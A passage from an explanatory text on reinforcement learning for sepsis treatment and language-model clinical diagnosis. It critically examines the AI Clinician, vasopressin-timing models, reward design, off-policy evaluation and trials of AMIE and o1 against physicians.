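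- s is the patient's state and a is the dose given
- r is the reward received straight after that dose
- s′ is the state the patient moves to
- max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any dose a′ in that next state
- γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count
- α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1 and sets how far each record moves the estimate.

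Suppose a dose has a value of 40 in the table. In one record, a patient received that dose, there was no immediate reward, and the patient moved to a state whose best value is 60. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the bracket is 0 + 59.4 − 40 = 19.4, and the dose's value rises by a tenth of that, to 41.94. If the only reward comes at the end, when the patient lives or dies, repeated passes through the records update the values of earlier and earlier doses to reflect it. The finished policy chooses the dose with the highest Q in each state.

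A program learning the board game Go can try a move, lose and play differently next time. A hospital can't let a program experiment on patients like that, so the program learns from records of the doses doctors chose. The "max" in the formula then becomes a weakness, because it picks the highest estimate, which may come from only three patients who did well by chance. Builders can keep the program close to what doctors usually did, where there are many records, or let it pursue higher estimates with little support in the records.

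### The AI Clinician

A team led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. The original version, described here, was later retrained for safety. The team built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis in the MIMIC-III database, using 80% to train 500 candidate models and the rest to choose one. They tested the chosen model on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units.

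The team took 48 variables for each patient, including vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and treatments. The MIMIC records ran from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The team divided these records into four-hour steps, at most 18 per patient. A clustering program grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 states. Two more states stood for death and discharge.

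The method assumes that a patient's future depends only on the present state and the next dose. A patient whose lactate has risen to 4 and one whose lactate has fallen to 4 could therefore be assigned the same state and get the same advice, although the first is getting worse and the second is getting better. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) calls this state aliasing.

The system had 25 possible actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each was none. The fourth level of fluid ran from 180 to 530 ml over four hours, and the fourth level of vasopressor from 0.22 to 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The man with pneumonia is on 0.35 micrograms of vasopressor. His doctor could lower that to 0.30 and give 500 ml of fluid over four hours, or leave it at 0.35 and give 200 ml. Both plans use the fourth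 level of fluid and the fourth level of vasopressor, so they are the same action in this system, though a doctor might think hard about the difference between them.

The reward was +100 if a patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. The discount factor was 0.99, so late deaths counted nearly as much as early ones. The team counted how often each dose led from one state to another, which let them use policy iteration, a relative of Q-learning. The program starts with a random policy, works out the value of each state under it, switches every state to its best dose, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the system would recommend only doses doctors had used reasonably often in that state.

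On a scale from −100 to +100, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5 in the test data, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The test records did not show survival at 90 days, so the team used deaths in hospital instead. On average the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

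Patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses died least often, and deaths rose as the doses moved further from the advice in either direction. This could be because the advice was good, or because of confounding, if doctors depart most from typical doses in the patients who are hardest to treat. The 84.5 is an estimate for a policy that nobody had followed, and the next section discusses how far such estimates can be trusted.

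The trial by Peake and colleagues found no benefit from a similar shift from fluid to vasopressors as a fixed strategy. If the AI Clinician's advice helps, the benefit therefore probably comes from matching doses to individual patients.

Researchers have kept much of this design. According to *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), studies of sepsis treatment have consistently used the same data and definition of the problem, although most of the recent ones replace the fixed groups of patients with continuous measurements. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) keeps the 25 actions and adds a language model. The language model, trained on doctors' decisions, proposes several likely doses, which keeps the choice close to ordinary practice. A second model then picks the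 dose with the highest estimated long-term value. The system writes its reasons only after making its choice, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the treatment, but the explanation also doesn't show how the system chose the dose.

### When to start vasopressin

The fullest recent example, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addresses the narrower question of when to start a drug. It used reinforcement learning to look for the best time to start vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels. Doctors often add vasopressin when norepinephrine isn't enough, but they disagree about when.

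The model was trained on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, all in septic shock and already on norepinephrine. It was then evaluated on 628 more patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others across the United States. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the model recommends only whether to start vasopressin, not what dose to give or when to stop.

In the outside hospitals, doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients. The model's rule would have given it to 87%, and usually sooner:

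| At the start of vasopressin (median) | Doctors | Model's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (SOFA, 0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The man with pneumonia is on a dose of 0.35, just below the typical dose at which these doctors added vasopressin and well above the typical dose for adding it under the rule.

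Patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when their doctors' decisions matched the rule, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so the ratio does not mean that 19% of deaths were avoidable. The analysis compared decisions hour by hour, and in most hours a match means only that the doctor did not start the drug and the rule did not recommend starting it. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% got it in the hour the rule recommended.

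Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the result in several ways, and it proved fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward the same weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1, meaning no effect. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it made both matching the rule and dying about 46% more likely. Murray and colleagues consider that a fairly low threshold, because the data didn't include, for example, when patients got the right antibiotics or whether surgeons had dealt with the source of infection. They add that randomised trials of drugs of this type, taken together, suggest at most a small reduction in deaths (relative risk 0.95, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04).

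A large trial has since tested earlier vasopressin directly. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that Peltan and colleagues randomly assigned hospitals to early or late strategies for 3,959 patients with septic shock. The early strategy recommended adding vasopressin once other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the late strategy recommended waiting until 0.4. After 28 days, 31.8% of patients had died under the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one, and the researchers concluded that starting early did not reduce deaths. In Europa Press' *Sepsis*, Peltan says doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

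The trial compared two fixed thresholds, so it did not test the model's rule, which also uses lactate, organ failure and time. But the rule, which gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, differs from ordinary practice largely by using the drug earlier and in more patients, and the trial makes it harder to believe that this saves many lives. The kidney results also differ. In the records, following the rule was associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.47), while in the trial the median number of days without such support was 29 under both strategies.

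### What the reward counts as good treatment

A reinforcement learning system pursues whatever its reward measures, so the people who write the reward decide what good treatment means. The choices in the vasopressin study show how much this matters. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive care clinicians, lists them:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
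| Lower lactate within six hours | +1 |
| Blood pressure back to target within four hours | +1 |
| Lower organ failure score within six hours | +3 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose within four hours | +1 |

The Bottom Line points out that a death can score as highly as a recovery. Leaving aside the other rewards, a patient who is well enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours scores 24 points. One who dies there after 44 hours also scores 24, which is 44 for the hours minus 20 for the death. This happens because the hourly points stop when a patient leaves intensive care, so a quick recovery can lower the total. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who dies scores slightly more, about 22.8 against 21.4 for the one who recovers.

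Murray and colleagues make the related criticism that small rewards for better measurements can add up over many hours until they outweigh the penalty for death. They recommend repeating the analysis with a penalty too large for this to happen. Some of these rewards also favour vasopressin almost automatically. The drug raises blood pressure and lets staff reduce norepinephrine, so giving it can earn points for both even if the patient is no more likely to survive.

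The AI Clinician's reward avoids this problem by counting only survival to 90 days, but it scores very different outcomes the same. A patient who walks out of hospital, one who is still on a ventilator at 90 days and one who dies on day 91 all earn +100. Kalimouttou and colleagues likewise had no information on survivors' memory, thinking or ability to look after themselves.

Suppose treatment A leaves 70 of 100 patients alive at 90 days, 35 of them severely disabled, while treatment B leaves 65 alive, 13 of them severely disabled. If the system scores each survival as +100 and each death as −100, A averages 40 points per patient and B averages 30, so it recommends A. If survival with severe disability scores 0 instead, A averages 5 and B averages 17, so it recommends B. Hospital data cannot settle whether 0 is the right score, because some people would value life with a severe disability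 as highly as any other, while others would refuse treatment that led to it.

Other designs reward different things. Liu and colleagues describe a system for taking patients off ventilators that loses points for each extra hour a patient stays on one. Peake and colleagues' measure, days alive and out of hospital, could also serve as a reward. It rewards getting home sooner but counts a day at home with severe disability the same as a day in good health.

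These rewards don't account for patients' wishes. The AI Clinician's team excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life, and the system could have learned the wrong lesson from the doses they gave. That was sensible for training, but the resulting policy is designed to maximize survival for every patient. If the man with pneumonia had told his family that he would not accept long-term dialysis, his doctor would have to allow for that separately, because survival on dialysis still receives the full +100.

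## Can a treatment policy be tested on past patients' records?

The AI Clinician's estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment, came from off-policy evaluation. This method uses the records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how well a new policy would do. Nobody should try new doses on septic patients without some evidence that they are safe, so such an estimate usually comes before any trial.

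A score of 84.5 implies a very large benefit. Each survivor counts as +100 and each death as −100, so a policy under which 8% of patients died would average at most 84. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. Taken literally, the estimate means the AI Clinician would have prevented about half of those deaths, or more. The team later gave a much lower figure, a possible 10% reduction in deaths, in a trial register entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*.

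### Importance sampling

The AI Clinician's team used importance sampling, which gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. For each four-hour step in a patient's record, the program takes the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the doctor gave, and divides it by the probability that doctors would choose that dose in the same state. Multiplying these ratios over all the steps gives the patient's weight:

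w(i) = Π [π_new(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)], multiplied over all steps of patient i

The weighted importance sampling estimate of the policy's value is then:

V = Σ w(i) R(i) / Σ w(i), summed over all patients

Here R(i) is the patient's total reward, and s and a are the state and the dose given, as before.

Suppose the new policy always gives the same dose in a given state. One patient has two steps on record, and the doctor gave the policy's dose at both. Doctors choose that dose half the time in the first state and a quarter of the time in the second, so the patient's weight is (1/0.5) × (1/0.25) = 8. This patient lived. A second patient, with a weight of 2, died. A third lived but has a weight of 0, because the doctor departed from the policy at one step. If survival scores 100 and death scores −100, the weighted average, ignoring discounting, is (8 × 100 − 2 × 100 + 0 × 100) / 10 = 60.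 This is the estimate of the policy's value.

The simpler, unweighted form of importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. In this example it gives 600/3 = 200, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. The unweighted form is correct on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be far off. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried it on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and got values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. The weighted form always stays within the range because it is an average of real outcomes, but it is biased when there is little data. Gottesman and colleagues add that extreme results from the unweighted form are a reason to distrust the weighted one too.

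### Effective sample size

If a fixed policy agrees with doctors at 70% of steps, independently at each step, the chance that it agrees throughout a ten-step history is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. About 28 of 1,000 patients would then contribute to the estimate, and the rest would have a weight of zero. Over 18 steps, the longest history in the AI Clinician's data, fewer than two patients in 1,000 would contribute.

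Gottesman and colleagues call the number of patients with non-zero weights the effective sample size. Statisticians also use a stricter version, (Σw)² / Σw², which is lower when a few patients carry most of the weight. In the example above, two patients have non-zero weights, but the stricter version gives only about 1.5 because one of them has four-fifths of the total weight.

In their test, Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients but an effective sample size of 25. These 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps (about 15 hours) compared with 13 steps for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched the actual treatment at every step for only 167 patients. The man with pneumonia, who is on a ventilator with failing kidneys, will probably need many more than four decisions, so patients like him would have almost no influence on such an estimate.

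The AI Clinician's team knew about this problem, so for the test they assumed that their policy would choose its recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. No patient then had a weight of exactly zero, but this adds less information than it seems to. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 doses, a single disagreement with the policy makes a patient's weight more than 2,000 times smaller than agreement would, other things being equal. The number of non-zero weights would therefore be reassuringly large, even though the result still depended mostly on a few patients.

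*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which three of the AI Clinician's five authors helped to write, concludes that learning from past records will be most reliable for refining existing practice rather than discovering new treatments. Records are least informative about the policies that differ most from ordinary care, which are also the ones with the most to offer if they work.

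### Simulated patients and combined methods

Another way to evaluate a policy is to build a model of how patients respond to each dose and run the policy on simulated patients. This method uses every record, but the result depends on the model. When Gottesman and colleagues tried it, their learned policy scored about 70, even though with their discount factor, saving every patient would have scored only about 50 for stays of average length.

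Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction and use the weighted records to correct it. The same learned policy seemed to do better than the doctors when evaluated with one such method, but not with a weighted method that used no model.

Researchers still rely on these tools. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, which describes the system that picks among doses proposed by a language model, reports a doubly robust estimate of the policy's value that is 0.214 above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). A second method, fitted Q evaluation, also estimated a higher value for the system's policy. This method learns a table or model of long-term values, much as Q-learning does, but for the policy under test instead of the best available dose.

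*EHR-MPC* (2026), which describes a sepsis system built around simulated patients, argues that neither simulation nor importance sampling is enough alone, and that agreement between them is stronger evidence. Relying on agreement is reasonable for errors that affect only one method. But both methods use the same records, so hidden confounding can bias both results in the same direction.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

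In the AI Clinician's own published figures, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 candidate models. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out this odd result a few months after the system appeared, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

The weighting makes a policy of no treatment look better than it is. It counts only patients whose doctors gave them neither drug, and doctors leave patients untreated mostly because they are less ill. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accept this explanation for the no-treatment policy but deny that the same bias favoured the AI Clinician, which recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

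Their reply shows that the AI Clinician did not score well simply by doing nothing, but not that its score was free of the bias. Any policy is judged mainly on patients whose doctors agreed with it, and Jeter and colleagues argue that a policy can keep deaths from counting against it by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases. Komorowski and colleagues answer that disagreement removes a case whether the policy or the doctor was right, and that nothing indicates that the scoring favoured healthier patients. A comparison of how ill the most heavily weighted patients were would be more convincing than either argument.

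Hidden confounding can make reinforcement learning give dangerous advice. One policy that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so training favored minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried on them.

Komorowski and colleagues defend their model of patients by showing that it fits the data. They simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy, and 22.47% of the simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. This close match tests the model only on the doses doctors chose. A model that did not separate a drug's effect from the severity of the illness could match the death rate just as well, and go wrong only when a new policy changed the doses.

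Treatments missing from the records can also distort the comparison. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) uses MIMIC-III records to compare always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it, scored on a measure based on organ failure where lower is better. A standard method gave scores of 66.3 for always giving fluid and 67.2 for never giving it, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. For the same patients, a method that allows for unrecorded treatments gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap, so the apparent benefit of fluid depended on an assumption about what was missing.

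Summarizing patients' records in four-hour steps can hide the order of events within a step. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, the doctor starts a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within four hours, the summary may show a normal average pressure and a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warn that the system could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four-hour steps are quite coarse and call them a compromise with the available data.

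The grouping of patients into states is also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Some of the differences may have been between neighbouring doses, but a doctor would still have reason to worry that the recommended treatment depended on a random starting point.

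In a related check, the AI Clinician's team kept their policy fixed and estimated the doctors' behaviour from 500 different groupings of the patients. The AI Clinician's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of the groupings, so its advantage was unclear in about a third.

**Unusual doses.** Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep the system from recommending doses that doctors rarely used. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Even at 5%, a few unusual patients can dominate the estimate, because one match with the recommended dose multiplies a patient's weight by about 20, and two in a row multiply it by about 400.

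The team presents the system as safe because it picks among doses that doctors already use. But when critics object that it gives vasopressors to too many patients, the team replies that AI may point to new or infrequent treatment patterns. These claims are in some tension, though both can be true, since familiar single doses can add up to an unfamiliar course of treatment. But the evaluation has to judge the whole course, and few past patients will have followed it.

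**Deaths and differences from the recommended dose.** The other main evidence for the AI Clinician was a graph of deaths against the difference between the given and recommended doses. Deaths were lowest where the two doses matched. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy they had trained, for random doses and for no treatment. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive much larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will look good on such a graph.

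Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in their version. It averages the difference in dose over a patient's whole stay, so someone who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

Jeter and colleagues did not yet have the AI Clinician's code, so they built their own version, which used one-hour steps and was trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below target for hours while their version recommended nothing. Komorowski and colleagues rightly object that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single case proves little, so the example is weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself. The two sides agree that the system should not yet guide treatment. Komorowski's team describe it as nowhere near ready for use as a medical device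 and say it needs testing on current patients.

### Altering the patient's measurements

Some researchers also check how closely a policy resembles ordinary care. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses three measures: how often the policy picks the doctor's dose, how much probability it assigns to that dose, and how far its full distribution of probabilities differs from the doctors'. A policy that scores badly on all three needs a good explanation, but one that scores well may have copied the doctors' mistakes, or copied decisions that were right for reasons missing from its data.

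*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) describes how withdrawn treatment can mislead a program. When doctors withdraw treatment from a dying patient, the records show vasopressors being reduced but don't label the decision to withdraw. A program trained on these records may learn that very ill patients need less support. The AI Clinician's team had tried to exclude such cases from its data.

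Their counterfactual audit looks for such errors by changing a patient's measurements and checking how the recommended dose changes. They compared MedDT, a model trained to imitate doctors' doses, with their own model, HCT-RL, which is not given earlier doses and so cannot simply continue them.

| Test on MIMIC-III | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reproducing doctors' doses (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
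| Value from fitted Q evaluation (higher is better) | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Change in dose after random changes to creatinine | 0.058 | 0.021 |
| Treatment as lactate rises | Falls about 15%, then partly recovers | Rises about 10% |
| Response to falling blood pressure when heart rate and lactate also worsen | Almost the same as for low pressure alone | Stronger than for low pressure alone |

MedDT did better on both standard measures but worse on every part of the audit. Tested on MIMIC-IV without retraining, it recommended less vasopressor when blood pressure, heart rate and lactate all worsened than when only blood pressure fell.

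This kind of audit needs no matching patient histories, so a small effective sample size does not limit it. It can also show a doctor a specific fault, which an average score cannot. But Ren and Liao designed both the tests and the model that passed them, and some of the tests are debatable. They treat creatinine as irrelevant to these doses, yet it measures kidney function, and a doctor might sensibly give less fluid to the man with pneumonia if his creatinine rose. Their lactate test combines fluid and vasopressor into one number, so it does not show which of them fell. The test also changes lactate while keeping everything else the same, which may produce combinations of values that no real patient has.

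The audit measures policies against treatment guidelines, so a policy that improves on them could fail. Passing shows only that the dose moves in the expected direction, and the dose could still be half a litre too high.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, a hospital connects a system to current patients' records and has it produce advice without showing that advice to the staff treating them. This can expose faults that tests on old records miss. For example, the AI Clinician's team acknowledged that some laboratory results in their data would not yet have reached the doctor when the decision was made. On a live ward, the system has to work without those results.

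The team planned this as their next step. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the study was to run in two NHS trusts, first with the advice hidden from the doctors on duty and then with it displayed. An ethics committee gave its opinion in January 2022. The target was 15 patients, according to the register entry reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva. That is enough to find problems with the data feed or frequent bad advice, but not rare dangers. Even if the system gave dangerous advice for none of the 15 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%, using the usual 95% limit.

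MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the register entry for the follow-up study, reports that researchers had already completed the first study, in which they showed off-duty intensive care doctors batches of patient data with identities concealed. In XP2, the system would run in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. Unlike in shadow running, doctors would see the advice. They would record whether each dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. The researchers would also log crashes, delays and missing data.

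These answers would show whether the system works on a ward and whether experienced doctors find its advice plausible, but not whether patients would live longer. The team intended XP2 as preparation for a large randomised trial that could test this.

A search found no published results from either study. The register copy for XP1 still lists it as enrolling, although the XP2 entry treats it as finished. *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), a copy of the bedside study's register entry, lists a planned end date of June 2023, a last update in February 2023 and an unknown status.

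## How do language models reach a diagnosis and a care plan?

The medicine recommenders and the AI Clinician start from a doctor's diagnosis. A language model can start earlier, with the patient's complaint, and can write a whole care plan instead of choosing from a fixed list of drugs or doses. But the way it reaches a diagnosis is much harder to follow than an older method that calculates a probability.

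### Diagnosis as a calculation

Suppose the doctor treating the man with pneumonia wonders whether he also has a blood clot in his lungs. Before any further test she puts the chance at 10%, which statisticians call the prior. A heart scan then shows a sign that, in this invented example, appears in 80% of patients with such a clot and 10% of similar patients without one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 8. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the ratio:

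odds after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio

The odds before the scan are 10 to 90, or 1/9. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8/9, a probability of 8/17 (about 47%). Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients like him, 100 have a clot and 80 of those show the sign, while 900 have no clot and 90 of those show it. So 80 of the 170 patients with the sign have a clot.

A colleague can check every step. He might object that 5% is a fairer prior for a patient already on drugs that prevent clots, which would lower the answer to about 30%. He might also doubt the likelihood ratio of 8, since severe lung disease can strain the heart too. But multiplying by a second likelihood ratio is correct only if the second finding adds independent evidence, which two signs of the same strained heart do not. For many findings, nobody has measured a ratio.

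A language model instead splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a probability for every token that could come next, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "the most likely diagnosis is", it might give "pneumonia" a probability of 0.7 and "pulmonary" 0.2. The 0.2 is the probability that "pulmonary" comes next in the text, not the probability that this man has a pulmonary embolism. A doctor can ask the model to state a prior and a likelihood ratio, but the model generates those numbers in the same way as the rest of its text, and its diagnosis may not depend on them.

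A model's probability estimates may still be good. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They gave it five primary care cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. For each case, they compared the model's estimates of how likely a diagnosis was, before and after a test, with those of an expert panel. The model did slightly better than the older GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more widely than either model's.

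A model's written reasoning is a less reliable sign of a right answer than it looks. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases and graded the reasoning of the 17 that showed it in full. About 91% of the graded reasoning met a proposed standard for high quality, yet the best model's overall accuracy was only 68%. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.56), but GPT-OSS 120B scored 8.9 out of 10 for reasoning and only 56% for accuracy.

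### The parts of a clinical system

Developers combine the language model with other software. A program first puts the patient's record into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The model may miss details in a long record even when the whole record fits. Braitsch and colleagues cite earlier research in which models missed information in the middle of long prompts.

Many systems then look up references, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A typical version cuts guidelines into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. It converts the question the same way, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the prompt. The model can then draw on a current guideline as well as its training data. But a passage on the right subject may still give advice that the doctor shouldn't follow. If the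 man's doctor had asked how much fluid to start with, the search might have returned the American guideline but not the European one, which disagrees with it.

Some systems repeat these steps as new information arrives. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an assistant that transcribes a consultation as it happens. A coordinating program sends the transcript to one component that searches more than 1,000 guidelines accepted by Spanish medical associations, and to another that proposes diagnoses. The doctor sees a changing list of possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggested questions. The assistant uses GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with no extra medical training. In 260 simulated consultations, 13 family doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases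 with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up, so the gain over ordinary practice may be smaller.

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text. As the conversation goes on, it updates a patient summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft plan (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). It uses these notes to choose its next question. A cardiology version also searches the web, then critiques its own draft before producing a final assessment.

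A system may also have tools, which are programs the model can call to fetch a test result or place an order. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 140 tools, in which the model has to question a simulated patient and choose the right examinations before it records a diagnosis.

### Missing, invented and misplaced facts

However many parts a system has, its advice is personal only to the extent that the record contains the relevant facts and the model uses them. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a trial of AMIE, reports both kinds of failure. AMIE received test reports without their dates. When two tests gave different figures for how well one patient's heart was pumping, it concluded that one of them must be wrong. Both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.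 In other cases, the reports contained the relevant fact but AMIE did not use it. For example, it recommended heart monitoring that a patient had already had.

A hallucination is a made-up statement that a model presents as fact. AMIE described excess muscle ridges in one patient's heart, though the scan report did not mention any. The system corrected itself when the cardiologist asked about them, but a doctor has to suspect an error before asking.

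Local circumstances are harder to get into a prompt. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule that doctors find by chance in a hospital patient. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, and an outpatient biopsy if the health system can ensure follow-up. A patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan instead, and one with a short life expectancy might just have repeat scans. The record may contain none of this information, and a model can still write a confident plan based on an unstated assumption about the patient or the hospital.

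Irrelevant text can also change the advice. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement, without changing the patient details, raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

### Comparisons with physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. It might have seen some of these cases in training, but its accuracy was not significantly lower on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%, compared with 79.8% on earlier ones). As with MYCIN's meningitis summaries, though, physicians had already done part of the work by writing up each case clearly.

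The same researchers ran a more realistic test using the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They gave o1, the full version of the model, and two experienced physicians each patient's record as it stood at three points in time, and asked for possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from a computer. The table shows how often the lists from o1 and each physician included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

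| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for nine more patients than the better physician, but by admission the difference was two. A separate study by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported that models name the final diagnosis well once the data are complete but struggle at the start of a case. The two findings are compatible because o1 was also least accurate at triage, but the physicians were even less accurate at that stage.

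The physicians in this test worked from text alone, without seeing the patient, so they lacked information they would normally use. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues add that emergency doctors often need to decide on admission and immediate treatment more than on an exact diagnosis. The title of their 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, makes a bolder claim than the published title. The published title fits the evidence better, especially as o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

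**Management decisions.** In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to make treatment and other management decisions for five written cases, using either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and the others scored 35.7%; the adjusted difference was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

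Expert panels had listed every answer they considered reasonable. Graders gave points for each listed answer a physician mentioned but took none away for wrong answers, so these percentages are not pass marks. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have raised scores partly by making the physicians' answers longer.

In the AMIE cardiology trial, O'Sullivan and colleagues used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a group of nine assessed each patient, and one of the two, chosen at random, had AMIE's help. Heart specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which. They preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. Important content was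 missing from 17.8% of assisted assessments and 37.4% of unassisted ones.

The cardiologists who used AMIE reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases, or seven patients. This count leaves out any hallucination they believed, so the trial can't support O'Sullivan and colleagues' reassurance that cardiologists usually caught them. The specialists' figure of 13.1% is a better measure of what the cardiologists missed, although it also includes the cardiologists' own mistakes.

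The trial used past records, and nobody took a history or examined a patient. The specialists who judged the assessments worked at the centre where the researchers had refined AMIE's instructions. The trial also did not measure whether patients did better, a question that later trials in clinics address.

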